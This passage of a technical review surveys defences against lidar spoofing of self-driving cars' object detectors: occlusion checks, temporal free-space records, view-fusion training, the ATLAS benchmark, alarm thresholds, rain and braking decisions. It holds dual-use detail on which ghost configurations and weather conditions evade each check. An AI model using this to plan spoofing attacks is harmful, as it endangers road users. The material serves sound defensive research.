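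Their rule needs one change before it can serve as a ghost check. It doesn't allow a hidden person to overlap a vehicle that the lidar detects, so it would treat a passenger getting out of a parked car as impossible. The check has to allow pedestrians to come out of vehicles, even though an attacker can then place a ghost pedestrian beside any parked car.

### Deciding that space is empty

This check depends on F containing only space that was actually empty. If the software marks a cell as empty while a child is crouching in it, the child will look like a spoofed object when they stand up. A beam that passes 1 m above a cell is therefore not enough evidence that the cell is empty.

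Returns from the road are a safer basis for marking space as empty. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), which concerns vehicles that share false lidar data, groups the returns by laser and by 1° sector. The method finds groups that contain only road points and marks the patch of ground they enclose as empty if no object points lie in it. On KITTI's lidar, neighbouring rows on the road 16 m away are about 0.9 m apart. Where the nearer row lands, the beam to the farther row is only 9 cm above the road, so anything taller between the rows would have blocked it. The method can therefore mark the whole patch as empty, including the parts that no beam touched.

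Robotics researchers have used records of empty space for years to pick out moving objects. *FreeDOM* (2025), a system for building maps without traffic, assumes that a lidar point in space known to be empty must belong to something that moved. This isn't enough to identify a spoofed object, because real cars also keep moving into space that was empty a moment ago. The software first has to match objects to their earlier positions and can then test the ones that have no match.

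This work does show where such records are unreliable. *Mapless Online Detection of Dynamic Objects in 3D Lidar* (2018) treats points at the border of empty space as uncertain because they may be surfaces that have just become visible. *Dynablox* (2023) waits for five sweeps, or half a second, before treating a cell as empty, because five sweeps are unlikely to all be wrong. In a ghost check, that delay would leave newly uncovered road unprotected for half a second but prevent many false alarms.

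Errors in the vehicle's own position are harder to deal with. If the estimated heading is wrong by 0.5°, everything 16 m away shifts by 14 cm, about as far as a pedestrian walks between sweeps. Walls and parked cars then seem to stand in space that earlier sweeps recorded as empty. *Dynablox* compensates by allowing some cells to become occupied again if the apparent movement is slow, so it can miss slow objects. That remedy would be a mistake in a ghost check because it would gradually mark a stationary ghost car's cells as occupied.

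An attacker can also target the position estimate, because many vehicles find their position by matching lidar sweeps. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that uses moving false points to mislead this matching, and a defence that compares the result with the position calculated from motion sensors. A temporal check would work better if it took the vehicle's short-term movement from wheel and motion sensors, since a laser can't affect them.

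### Later detectors

Later detectors mostly use cameras and address other attacks. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) detects spoofed sensors in real time by checking consistency across space and time. Three of the team, Xu, Deng and Zhang, extended the approach to robots in general in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (2025). Their detector picks out distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners, works out their 3D positions from earlier images, and predicts where each point should appear in the next image. To check a detected object, it uses only the points inside the object's box and the movement that the vehicle's software reports for the object. A large average difference between the predicted and actual positions means that the reported object doesn't match the scene.

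They report detecting up to 99.5% of attacks in under 100 ms, without a neural network. Their object attacks hid obstacles or changed their labels. In simulation, they did this by altering messages inside the driving software, for example to label an obstacle as a bird. A moving ghost car should fail this test, because the image points inside its box belong to the road and stay still. A stationary ghost probably wouldn't fail, because the software would report no movement and the road points behind it wouldn't move either.

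Other checks test whether an object moves as its label implies. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) compares an object's track with its label, accounting for the vehicle's own speed. It reports a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% against attackers who know the check. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) links the objects in a scene and their movements in one statistical model to find labels that don't fit. Both methods were designed for attacks that make a camera mislabel a real object, so the reported rates don't apply to lidar ghosts.

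Comparing an object's position across sweeps might expose spoofed objects. At ten sweeps a second, the 35 cm jitter that Sato and colleagues measured in their spoofed objects would look like movement at 3.5 m/s that keeps changing direction. A real car braking at 8 m/s² changes its speed by only 0.8 m/s between sweeps. Detectors also misplace the boxes of real cars, so one jump is weak evidence, but several in a row along the line of sight would be suspicious. The check would have to use the raw positions, because tracking software smooths out such jumps.

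A roadside mirror board hides the space behind it, where a reflected vehicle appears to stand. The record lists that space as unseen unless the lidar viewed it earlier from another angle, so the reflection can pass as an object that has just come into view. *MirrorGuard* instead looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors. A mirror is opaque, so if a beam's path crosses one and its return appears to come from beyond it, the return can't have come straight from an object there.

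The software then checks the suspected reflection over several sweeps, partly by its brightness. The pulse hits the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% of the normal strength. That loss is too small to identify a reflection by itself, since dark asphalt is even dimmer, so *MirrorGuard* uses brightness only for objects seen in a suspected mirror. It holds back returns from those directions until the check is complete and passes on all others immediately.

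On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, the software removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's returns, and 98.30% of the returns it removed were false. It took an average of 59 ms per sweep on an ordinary processor. In simulated drives without the software, the lidar-equipped vehicle stopped for the reflection and a following car hit it from behind. Neither happened when the software was running. The method needs the reflection to stay in view for several sweeps and isn't designed for curved or moving mirrors.

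## Training the detector itself to respect occlusion

The checks described so far test the detector's output or the raw points without changing the detector. The alternative is to train the detector to recognize occlusion and give ghosts a low score.

A separate check such as CARLO is easier to add and inspect, because it needs no retraining and an engineer can look up the ratio that made it reject a box. But CARLO depends on boxes that the detector may have drawn badly. A detector that has learned about occlusion can use evidence from occlusion before it draws a box, but the builder has to retrain it, probably accept some loss of ordinary accuracy, and rely on tests to find out what it has learned.

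### Why the front view helps

Because its layers respond mainly to local patterns, a detector can link a half-hidden car to the van in front of it only if the two are close together in its input. Suppose the van's edge is 8 m away at a bearing of 5.0°, and the first visible part of the car is 14 m away at 5.2°. Seen from above in cells of 0.25 m, they are about 24 cells apart. In the front view, they are next to each other. Sun and colleagues assign each point (x, y, z) to a pixel with

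column = ⌊atan2(y, x) / Δ_h⌋

row = ⌊atan2(z, √(x² + y²)) / Δ_v⌋

where Δ_h and Δ_v are the lidar's horizontal and vertical steps and the brackets mean rounding down. With steps of 0.18°, the van's edge falls in column 27 and the car in column 28. If the lasers are unevenly spaced, as on KITTI's lidar, the laser's number makes a better row index.

A sparse ghost also looks wrong in this view. A real car at 6 m fills a solid block of about 2,000 pixels with similar distances, whereas a 60-point ghost appears as scattered near pixels among pixels that show the road behind it.

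A detector that uses only the front view is mediocre, because a nearby car covers far more pixels than a distant one and objects at different depths appear close together. Newer designs combine the front view with a 3D or top-down view. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two of them, MV3D and MVF, on top of PointPillars, using only lidar data. On KITTI's moderate difficulty level, average precision on cars was 77.12 for MV3D and 79.15 for MVF, compared with 76.87 for PointPillars alone. But spoofing attacks succeeded against both as often as against PointPillars.

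To find out why, the team set all the front-view features to zero and measured accuracy again. It fell only slightly, so the networks were relying mostly on the 3D or top-down features. Both designs had the evidence of occlusion in their input, but ordinary training did little to make them use it.

### Scoring the points before drawing boxes

Sequential view fusion, the design that Sun and colleagues built in response, makes the front view harder to ignore by using it first:

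1. A segmentation network, which labels individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, takes the front view and gives each point a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to a vehicle.
2. The software attaches that score to the point in 3D, alongside its coordinates and intensity.
3. An ordinary detector, PointPillars or PointRCNN, draws boxes from the points and their scores.

In the front view, labelling points is easier than drawing boxes because the network doesn't have to infer the size of an object it can only partly see. When the team set the scores to zero, the evidence suggested that the front view now mattered more to the final result, unlike in the earlier designs.

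The mean attack success rate against the same ghosts was 2.3%, less than half of CARLO's. For ghosts with the maximum of 200 points, the rate fell from more than 95% to below 4.5%. The table shows the loss in average precision on cars at KITTI's three difficulty levels.

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 86.56 | 76.87 | 72.09 |
| PointPillars with sequential view fusion | 85.93 | 74.12 | 70.19 |
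| PointRCNN | 88.80 | 78.58 | 77.64 |
| PointRCNN with sequential view fusion | 88.12 | 76.56 | 74.81 |

The loss is under one point on easy cars but two to three points on most of the others, which include the partly hidden ones. Sun and colleagues blame the two-stage training, because the detector learns to rely on segmentation scores that are distributed differently on the training scenes than on new ones. They say that the extra missed cars would not affect driving and that better training could recover the loss, but they don't demonstrate that it could. CARLO, by comparison, slightly improved average precision.

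### The adaptive test

Sun and colleagues couldn't run Cao's optimised attack directly on the new design, because the attack targets Apollo and they couldn't retrain Apollo. Instead, they fed the segmentation network ghosts that had fooled Apollo. The points in each ghost scored below 0.08 on average, while points on real vehicles averaged about 0.73.

An attacker who knows the design could search for the bearing and distance that give the ghost's points the highest average score. In a further test that assumed such an attacker, no ghost's points averaged as high as 0.2.

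This is better evidence than the adaptive test of CARLO, because the search at least targeted the quantity that the defence uses. But it has the same main limitation, which is that it moved each ghost as a rigid whole. The attacker therefore couldn't rearrange the points, although their arrangement is what reveals a sparse ghost in the front view. An attacker with a copy of the network could adjust the distance of every point separately. The search was also still limited to 200 points, and it didn't include the detector that uses the segmentation scores. That detector may report a car whose points have low scores or reject one whose points have high scores.

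### Adding ghosts to the training data

A simpler idea is to include spoofed objects, labeled as background, in the detector's training data. Sun and colleagues generated 100 new spoofed objects of 60 points each and inserted two at random into every KITTI training scene, in open places where nothing could have hidden the rest of a car. They then retrained PointPillars and PointRCNN and attacked both detectors with other 60-point spoofed objects.

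The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but accuracy on cars in KITTI's hard category dropped by more than 10%. That is a poor tradeoff, since most attacks still succeeded.

The likely reason is that the new labels contradicted the old ones. Sixty points shaped like the corner of a car are labeled a vehicle when a van hides the rest, but not when the road is clear. A network that can't connect those points to the van gets the same pattern with two different labels, so training can only make it less confident about both. Sun and colleagues conclude that these designs cannot learn occlusion correctly. Their experiment supports that for two detectors without a front view, trained on a small set of ghosts. They did not test this training on sequential view fusion, where the network could at least distinguish the two cases.

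### Nine newer detectors in ATLAS

The detectors in those experiments date from 2020 or earlier. ATLAS, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, covers nine detector designs from 2021 to 2026. It consists of twelve altered versions of the Waymo validation data, with more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives. Six contain ghosts, and the other six are missing points around a real vehicle.

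To make a ghost, the team takes the recorded points of a real vehicle, rotates them by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°), and places them on the road 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side. It then simulates occlusion by keeping only the nearer of the real and false points on each beam, except that when the false point is nearer, a second return survives 1% of the time. Each ghost has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. It stays for 32 sweeps, disappears for 32 and comes back.

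In half of the ghost versions, the ghost keeps a fixed position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the others, it stays at a fixed place on the road while the car approaches, and the 15 to 20 m distance applies to the last of the 32 sweeps. An attack counts as successful if a reported box overlaps the ghost's true box by at least 70%. The rates below therefore leave out badly placed boxes that could still make a car brake.

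The removal attacks cover a sector 10° to 60° wide and succeed if none of the detector's boxes matches the real vehicle. Clean accuracy is mean average precision at Waymo's stricter difficulty level.

| Detector | Sweeps used | Clean accuracy | Ghost of 100–200 points, moving with the car | Ghost of 500–1,000 points, moving with the car | Ghost of 500–1,000 points, fixed to the road | Removal, 60° sector |
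|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 11% | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 11% | 12% | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 7% | 23% | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 12% | 20% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 12% | 28% | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, four sweeps | 4 | 69.1 | 12% | 29% | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, four sweeps | 4 | 74.7 | 13% | 35% | 46% | 53% |
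| MSF, eight sweeps | 8 | 74.4 | 14% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 14% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that detectors with higher clean accuracy are better at finding a car whose points are missing but are more easily fooled by a ghost. They ranked the nine detectors on resistance to each kind of attack, and one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other (R² = 0.87).

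Accuracy is only part of the explanation. In the column for ghosts fixed to the road, every single-sweep detector is between 32% and 37%, although their clean accuracy ranges from 65.7 to 74.0. Every multi-sweep detector is at 45% or above, including the four-sweep CenterPoint, which is less accurate than DSVT. The removal column shows the same split. A persistent ghost gives a multi-sweep detector false points from several sweeps to combine, which may matter more than the detector's accuracy. For ghosts that move with the car, accuracy seems to matter more, since DSVT with one sweep does about as badly as CenterPoint with four. The nine detectors are also not all independent cases, because both versions of MSF and PTT start from boxes proposed by the four-sweep CenterPoint.

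Average precision, the usual accuracy score, barely changes under the attack. CenterPoint's fell from 65.7 to 65.2 in the setting where it accepted 32% of the ghosts, so a team that tracks only this score would miss the problem. Raising the detector's confidence threshold would not remove the ghosts, because in most settings at least a fifth of the detected ones scored above 0.7. Adding cameras did not help LoGoNet either, even though its images showed no car. LoGoNet uses images to enrich the lidar features and has no step that checks whether the two sensors agree.

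### Detectors that trust the newest sweep

A multi-sweep detector could in principle act as a temporal check by lowering its confidence in a car that was absent a tenth of a second ago. Zhang and colleagues tracked the success rate sweep by sweep and found that these detectors rely mostly on the current sweep.

The clearest example is a removal attack over a 40° sector. Against the four-sweep CenterPoint, the success rate rose from zero to about 47% when only the current sweep was attacked, and to about 90% when all four were. When the current sweep became clean but the other three were still corrupted, the rate fell to about 15%. The success rate against PTT fell from about 85% to 10% at the same moment, with 31 of its 32 sweeps still corrupted.

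Giving the current sweep so much weight helps with a hidden car, because the detector finds the car again as soon as its points return. Ghosts also faded once clean sweeps arrived. But the detector then makes little use of earlier sweeps that showed an empty road, so its memory cannot replace the separate temporal check described above.

### Pasting objects into training scenes

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training practice makes detectors accept ghosts. Yan, Mao and Li introduced it in 2018 with their detector in *SECOND*. Most driving scenes contain few labelled objects, which slowed training and limited accuracy. The team therefore saved the points of every labelled object in the training data and appended a random selection to each scene's point cloud. Their only check was to discard an added object if it collided with another.

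The procedure leaves the road visible behind a pasted car. If a van hid half of the car in the original scene, the procedure pastes the visible half without the van. Both are signs of a ghost, yet the network is trained to treat the object as real. *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, Ziglar and colleagues, 2019) shows a trailer pasted behind a solid wall. Detectors are still trained this way. *PointSlice* (2025) describes a detector trained with pasted objects of as few as five points, and the original training of *DSVT* (2023), one of the detectors in ATLAS, used pasting until the last pass through the data.

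Pasting might also explain why training on ghosts worked so badly. PointPillars and PointRCNN normally train with pasting. If Sun and colleagues kept it, the same training scenes contained pasted fragments labelled as cars and spoofed fragments labelled as background, with no physical difference between them.

But pasting can explain only one of the weaknesses that Sun and colleagues found. It could teach a network that a car may appear as a fragment even when nothing is in front of it. Because pasting leaves an object at about its original distance from the sensor, it could not teach the network that a car 6 m away may have the point spacing of one at 40 m.

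### How strong the evidence is

The most direct evidence that pasting produces false detections comes from a study of ordinary accuracy that ran no spoofing attacks. In *Real-Aug*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained CenterPoint on nuScenes with and without pasting. With pasting, the detector found more of the real bicycles but also reported more that didn't exist. However, they attribute the errors to several kinds of unrealistic scene, such as cyclists on a motorway, and to crowding. Pasting raised the ratio of bicycle cells to background cells 19-fold, which makes a network more likely to report bicycles where there are none.

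The ATLAS results fit this explanation imperfectly. If strong detectors were vulnerable because they disregard occlusion, they should accept many more sparse ghosts than weak detectors do, since sparse ghosts break the rules of occlusion most. But among ghosts that move with the car, the eight-sweep MSF accepted only 3 percentage points more than CenterPoint when the ghosts had 100–200 lidar points, and 29 percentage points more when they had 500–1,000. On Waymo's lidar, whose columns are 0.136° apart, about 640 beams would meet the back of a car 17.5 m away if the rows are 1/3° apart. A ghost of 500–1,000 points can therefore block most of the beams that a real car would, and a detector may accept it simply because it is good at recognising cars.

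Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the vulnerability, either that memory amplifies false points or that pasting teaches detectors to accept them. They added a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking to separate the two. Their argument is indirect because they did not retrain any detector without pasting.

The module attaches to PHiM, the detector described in *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025), which processes a sweep sector by sector as the lidar turns. The module estimates which cells in each sector are occupied by objects, predicts the next sector from the previous ones, averages the prediction with what the lidar recorded, and drops cells with low confidence before detection begins.

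The module lowered the success rate of removal attacks in all six settings, by 0.03 to 4.6 percentage points. It raised the success rate of ghost attacks in five of six settings, for example from 24.4% to 30.2% for medium ghosts fixed to the road. The rate fell only for the densest ghosts moving with the car, from 28.2% to 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues reason that pasting is the more likely cause, because the module works within one sweep and so errors can't have built up over time.

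That conclusion is too strong, because there may be a third explanation. The module also raised PHiM's clean accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3, so it may have made the detector better at finding any group of points that resembles a car. Its training target was the space inside labelled boxes, which rewards it for recognising objects, not for detecting that beams pass through them. Its memory covers neighbouring sectors of the same sweep, so it has no record that the road was empty a tenth of a second earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a memory of empty space across sweeps would help a detector reject ghosts.

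### Training data that obeys occlusion

Several teams have made pasting more realistic to improve ordinary detection accuracy. Hu and colleagues trace the beams through each altered scene, then correct it by either culling or drilling. Culling deletes the parts of a pasted object that something nearer would hide, while drilling deletes whatever stands in front of the object. On nuScenes, mean average precision was 34.0 with drilling, 33.5 with ordinary pasting, 32.9 with culling and 31.3 with no pasting. Culling did worst of the three pasting methods because it removed many of the buses and trailers. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) also handles occlusion when placing objects. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that accuracy fell when drilling was used on objects already in sensible places.

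Drilling is the wrong choice for resisting ghosts because it makes hidden objects visible by deleting the returns from whatever hid them. Culling is better but incomplete. If a van hid half of a car in the original scene, that half is still missing after culling, and the new scene has no van to explain the gap. A builder would have to paste only objects that were in full view in their original scenes, then delete both the parts that the new scene hides and the returns that the pasted object would block.

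Hu and colleagues also gave PointPillars a map of free space as an extra input, with every 0.25 m cell marked as free, occupied or unknown. The map is close to the information behind CARLO's ratio f, and it gives the network direct access to the free-space evidence that a ghost contradicts. Adding it raised mean average precision from 31.5 to 35.4, with larger gains on heavily hidden cars than on fully visible ones. Computing the map took 24 ms per sweep on one processor thread. Hu and colleagues did not test it against spoofing, and the earlier view-fusion designs suggest that a network may neglect such an input.

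The missing experiment is to train three versions of a detector, one without pasting, one with ordinary pasting, and one with pasting that obeys occlusion, and then attack each with ghosts of 60 to 200 points. For a fair comparison, each version's confidence threshold should be set so that all three find the same share of real, partly hidden cars. On nuScenes, leaving pasting out would barely reduce accuracy, since Zhan and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 59.4 for CenterPoint without pasting and 59.5 with it. On KITTI, which has far less data, leaving it out lowered PointPillars' accuracy on cyclists from 63.2% to 42.9%.

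## Setting thresholds, counting false alarms and deciding what the car does

Each check produces a number, such as CARLO's g or Shadow-Catcher's anomaly score. Developers have to decide how high that number can go before the software raises an alarm, and what the car does after an alarm. Both decisions depend mainly on how the check scores genuine objects, because almost every object a car encounters is genuine.

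### Choosing a threshold

To set a threshold, the builder scores many genuine objects and many ghosts and compares the two sets of scores. If the sets don't overlap, any value in the gap works, as with CARLO's ratio f on KITTI. They usually overlap, so a stricter threshold catches more ghosts but also flags more genuine objects. An ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold.

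Hau and colleagues used such curves to pick Shadow-Catcher's threshold of 0.2. Cho and colleagues chose the ADoPT settings that came closest to perfect detection with no false alarms. ADoPT missed 4.8% of sweeps attacked with ghost pedestrians and flagged 4.5% of clean ones, which gives a distance of √(0.048² + 0.045²), or 0.066.

That rule gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, which makes sense only if attacks are about as common as clean sweeps and both errors cost the same. A more general rule is to flag an object with score s when

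p(s | ghost) / p(s | genuine) > (C_F / C_M) · P(genuine) / P(ghost)

where C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of missing a ghost. With equal costs and one ghost per million objects, the score would have to be a million times likelier to come from a ghost than from a genuine object.

It is safer to set the threshold from genuine objects alone, because an attacker can change how spoofed objects score but has less influence over ordinary traffic. The builder chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, sets the threshold to meet it, and then measures how many spoofed objects pass. Very low false alarm rates take a lot of data to establish. If a check raises no false alarms on n independent genuine objects, the builder can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. KITTI's 7,481 labelled scenes contain roughly 38,000 objects, so a check that raised no false alarms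 on any of them could still have a rate of up to about one in 12,000.

### Two older checks on a new lidar

A threshold that works on one lidar can fail on another. The main evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes. The figures are percentages of sweeps flagged. There are two clean columns because the clean sweeps for the two kinds of attack came from different parts of nuScenes.

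| Check | Clean (dense test) | Dense ghost car | Dense ghost pedestrian | Clean (sparse test) | Sparse ghost car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 54.4 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 98.6 | 56.9 | 16.6 | 53.5 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 98.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 84.2 |
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 9.3 | 85.4 |

CARLO's 47% false alarm rate is a share of sweeps, while Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% is a share of objects, so the two can't be compared directly. If a check wrongly flags a share p of genuine objects and its errors are independent, it flags a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of clean sweeps with n objects each. With ten objects per sweep, Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% of objects corresponds to 51% of sweeps, and CARLO's 47% of sweeps corresponds to about 6% of objects.

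The more serious problem is that adding a dense ghost barely changed CARLO's result. An attacked sweep contains the same genuine objects as a clean one, so it should trigger at least as many alarms even if CARLO never detects the ghost. A rise in the alarm rate from 47.2% to 48.0% would mean that CARLO flagged about 1.5% of the ghost cars, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 362 attacked sweeps.

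The difference between the lidars could explain this. The beams of nuScenes's 32-laser lidar are spaced about 0.34° by 1.3° apart, so roughly 300 would hit the back of a car 8 m away, compared with about 1,800 from KITTI's lidar. A 200-point ghost could block two thirds of the 300, giving a g of about 0.33, whereas on KITTI its g would be about 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the ghost on KITTI but accept it on nuScenes.

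Cho and colleagues instead blame bounding boxes that fit loosely or contain no real object, which could explain the alarms in clean sweeps. If the detector reports a car where there is only road, CARLO will flag it, and the test will count this useful correction as a false alarm.

An error in rebuilding CARLO is also possible, but less likely because two of its four authors, Cao and Mao, also worked on ADoPT. None of these explanations has been tested directly. A builder could tell them apart by running CARLO on KITTI with half the lasers removed, and on nuScenes with the labelled boxes instead of the detector's.

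For 3D-TC2, the new information is mostly in the clean columns. Its detection rates for dense ghosts match those already published by You and colleagues, which count only ghosts that the detector reported. The detector had therefore drawn boxes around the pedestrians that 3D-TC2 missed. SECOND reported 158 of the 362 ghost pedestrians, and 3D-TC2 flagged 75 of those, or 21% of all the attacked sweeps.

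Data from You's team also suggest that false alarms are more likely for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. In clean sweeps, more than 80% of the cells under vehicle boxes had the matching label. The share was only 53% to 58% under pedestrian boxes, just above the majority that 3D-TC2 requires, and below 10% under cyclist boxes, so nearly all cyclist boxes would fail. The team attributes the low shares to oversized pedestrian boxes and a shortage of cyclists in the training data.

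### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose a car has ten genuine objects around it and runs Shadow-Catcher's score on each one ten times a second. At a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object, those 100 checks produce about seven false alarms a second.

If one checked object in a million is a ghost, a billion checks would include 1,000 ghosts. At its detection rate of 94%, the score would flag 940 of them, along with about 69 million genuine objects. Only about one alarm in 73,000 would be for a ghost.

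One in a million is a high estimate of how common attacks are, since at 100 checks a second it means a ghost in one sweep every 2.8 hours of driving. Shadow-Catcher's clustering stage would remove some of the false alarms, but even if it removed 99% of them and kept every ghost, only about one alarm in 730 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one genuine object in a million.

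ADoPT has the same problem. Its best false alarm rate is 4.5% of clean sweeps, or about one false alarm every two seconds at ten sweeps a second.

### Waiting for several sweeps or checks to agree

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. The table applies several rules to Shadow-Catcher's rates, assuming that errors in different sweeps are independent and the car makes 100 checks a second.

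| Sweeps that must fail | Genuine objects flagged | Ghosts flagged | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6.9% | 94% | 0.14 seconds |
| 3 of 5 | 0.30% | 99.8% | 3.4 seconds |
| 4 of 5 | 0.011% | 96.8% | 93 seconds |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00016% | 73.4% | 1.8 hours |

Checking an object over five sweeps delays the decision by half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. Requiring three or four failures out of five catches more ghosts than a single sweep does, because the rule still catches a ghost that occasionally passes.

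Real errors are not independent from sweep to sweep, though. If a wall behind a parked car causes a false alarm in one sweep, the wall is still there in the next and can cause another. If 1% of genuine objects fail every sweep for reasons like this, the five-of-five rule flags all of them, producing one false alarm a second. That is more than 6,000 times the rate in the table, and requiring more sweeps wouldn't lower it. To get a realistic figure, a builder should follow objects through recorded drives and count how many fail in several consecutive sweeps.

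The same problem limits what a builder gains by combining different checks. If two checks wrongly flag shares p and q of genuine objects, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both flag

pq + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

With p and q at 6.9%, both checks would flag 0.48% of genuine objects if their errors were independent, but 2.4% if the correlation ρ between their errors were 0.3. CARLO's g and Shadow-Catcher's score would probably be well correlated, because both count returns from behind the object and both are less reliable when the box is too wide. A check of earlier sweeps uses different evidence, so combining it with either of them should work better than combining the two.

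If the software acts only when an object fails both checks, an attacker needs to fool just one. Acting when an object fails either check forces the attacker to fool both, but the false alarm rate is then nearly the sum of the two checks' rates, or 13% of genuine objects in this example. A sensible compromise is to let failure of either check trigger something harmless, such as a closer look with another sensor, and to require failure of both before the car does anything drastic.

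### Rain and other ordinary failures

Shadow-Catcher relies on lidar returns from the road behind a ghost, but a wet road may not provide them because a film of water reflects the pulse away from the lidar. *Rain-Reaper* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with a VLP-16 on a stationary vehicle, using 100 wet and 100 dry scans. The wet road returned over 88% fewer points. Straight ahead and more than 5 m away, the lidar recorded almost no road points where shadows would fall, compared with about 300 on the dry road.

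They then inserted simulated ghost cars into the scans and found Shadow-Catcher ineffective beyond 10 m on the wet road. This result alone doesn't contradict Hau and colleagues, who never claimed that Shadow-Catcher worked beyond 10 m. But the shortage of road points from 5 m onward suggests that it would also fail within its intended range, at least on this sparse lidar.

When lidar returns from a wet road are missing, every object seems to cast a clean shadow, so the check accepts ghosts and real objects alike. This failure produces no alarms, so a builder who monitored only false alarms would conclude that the check worked better in rain. The software should compare the number of returns from open road with the number that the beam angles predict, and mark the check as unavailable when too many are missing. The record of empty space also relies on road returns, so it needs the same safeguard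 for as long as the road is wet, even after the rain stops.

A later article by Capraru and colleagues, *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (2026), argues that CARLO would fail too. If a ghost has 20 points and the road behind it returns nothing, g is 0/20, the value for a perfectly solid object. Capraru and colleagues had no complete implementation of CARLO to test, but this calculation supports their argument. Twenty points can be enough for an attack. In *Rain-Reaper*, Capraru and colleagues chose the points with a search algorithm, and PointPillars reported the resulting ghost as a car in 94% of attempts on KITTI scenes.

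Counting points against distance should be more reliable, because it treats beams that return nothing as evidence that the object is fake. About 1,200 of KITTI's beams meet a car's box at 10 m, so a 20-point ghost would have a ratio s of under 0.02 whether the road is wet or dry. However, real cars also lose points in rain. In simulations by Capraru and colleagues, a car 10 to 15 m from a 64-laser lidar returned 517 to 965 points in clear weather and 475 to 961 in rain of 30 mm an hour. At 20 to 24 m, the same rain reduced the range from 175–259 points to 9–124. A threshold set in dry weather should therefore still work at 15 m but would reject many real cars beyond 20 m.

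Their argument against the temporal checks is weaker. They point out that a car 13 m away may return 100 points in moderate rain and 50 in very heavy rain, and that the rain rate can jump from 2 to 12 mm an hour in under 30 seconds. But ADoPT compares a sweep with the previous second of data, and such a change would have little effect in that time. It also looks for clusters with no earlier points, not for changes in the number of points. Rain is more likely to cause false alarms when a distant object disappears from the data for a full second and then returns.

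Capraru and colleagues expect snow and dense fog to weaken the checks in similar ways, because both can leave water on the road. Dust makes the lidar returns from the road patchy without wetting it. Capraru and colleagues haven't tested any of these conditions.

*Seeing is Deceiving* notes that glass, polished metal and wet roads cause false reflections in ordinary driving, which engineers usually treat as noise. For example, a car reflected in a shop window may appear to stand inside the shop. A check that flags this car is correct that nothing is there, but reporting it as an attack would be a false alarm. The driving software only needs to know whether the object is real, so a builder should keep that result separate from any security warning.

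### Whether to ignore a flagged object

The most drastic response is to delete the flagged object from the scene. If q is the probability that the object is a ghost, deleting it makes sense only when

q / (1 − q) > C_H / C_B

where C_H is the cost of ignoring a real object and C_B the cost of braking for nothing. In the example above, q was about 1 in 73,000, so deletion would be justified only if needless braking were about 73,000 times worse than ignoring a real pedestrian.

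If, for illustration, ignoring the pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than braking for a ghost, the probability q that a flagged object is a ghost has to exceed 99.9%. With one ghost in a million objects, the check could wrongly flag only about one genuine object in a billion. No published check comes close to this standard. Showing that a check met it would take about three billion tests without a false alarm, or nearly a year of nonstop driving at 100 tests a second. It would take much longer in practice because repeated tests of the same parked car are not independent.

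The people who designed these checks also advise caution. Sun and colleagues would have the car brake for any ghost dense enough to match a real vehicle. You and colleagues say that when 3D-TC2 is wrong, the vehicle should put safety first and prevent a collision. The car can't tell which alarms are mistakes, so in practice this means braking for flagged objects too. You's team and Hau's also suggest using their checks after an incident to search recorded data for ghosts.

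Braking is also risky because a following car may hit the vehicle from behind, as happened in MirrorGuard's simulated drives. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop. Capraru and colleagues put the distance at 24 m on a wet road. Shadow-Catcher covers only the nearest 10 m, so a car at this speed has to start braking for a stationary object before the check can produce a result. After that, the check can only help decide when to release the brakes.

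An object that first appears 40 m ahead leaves more room. Braking gently at 3 m/s² stops the car from 50 km/h in 32 m, so the car can start braking at once while a longer-range check gathers five sweeps. If the object turns out to be a ghost, the car has lost about 5 km/h. If an object first appears at 6 m, the car has no time to wait for the check. Full braking from 50 km/h wouldn't avoid a collision if the object were real, but it would cut the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

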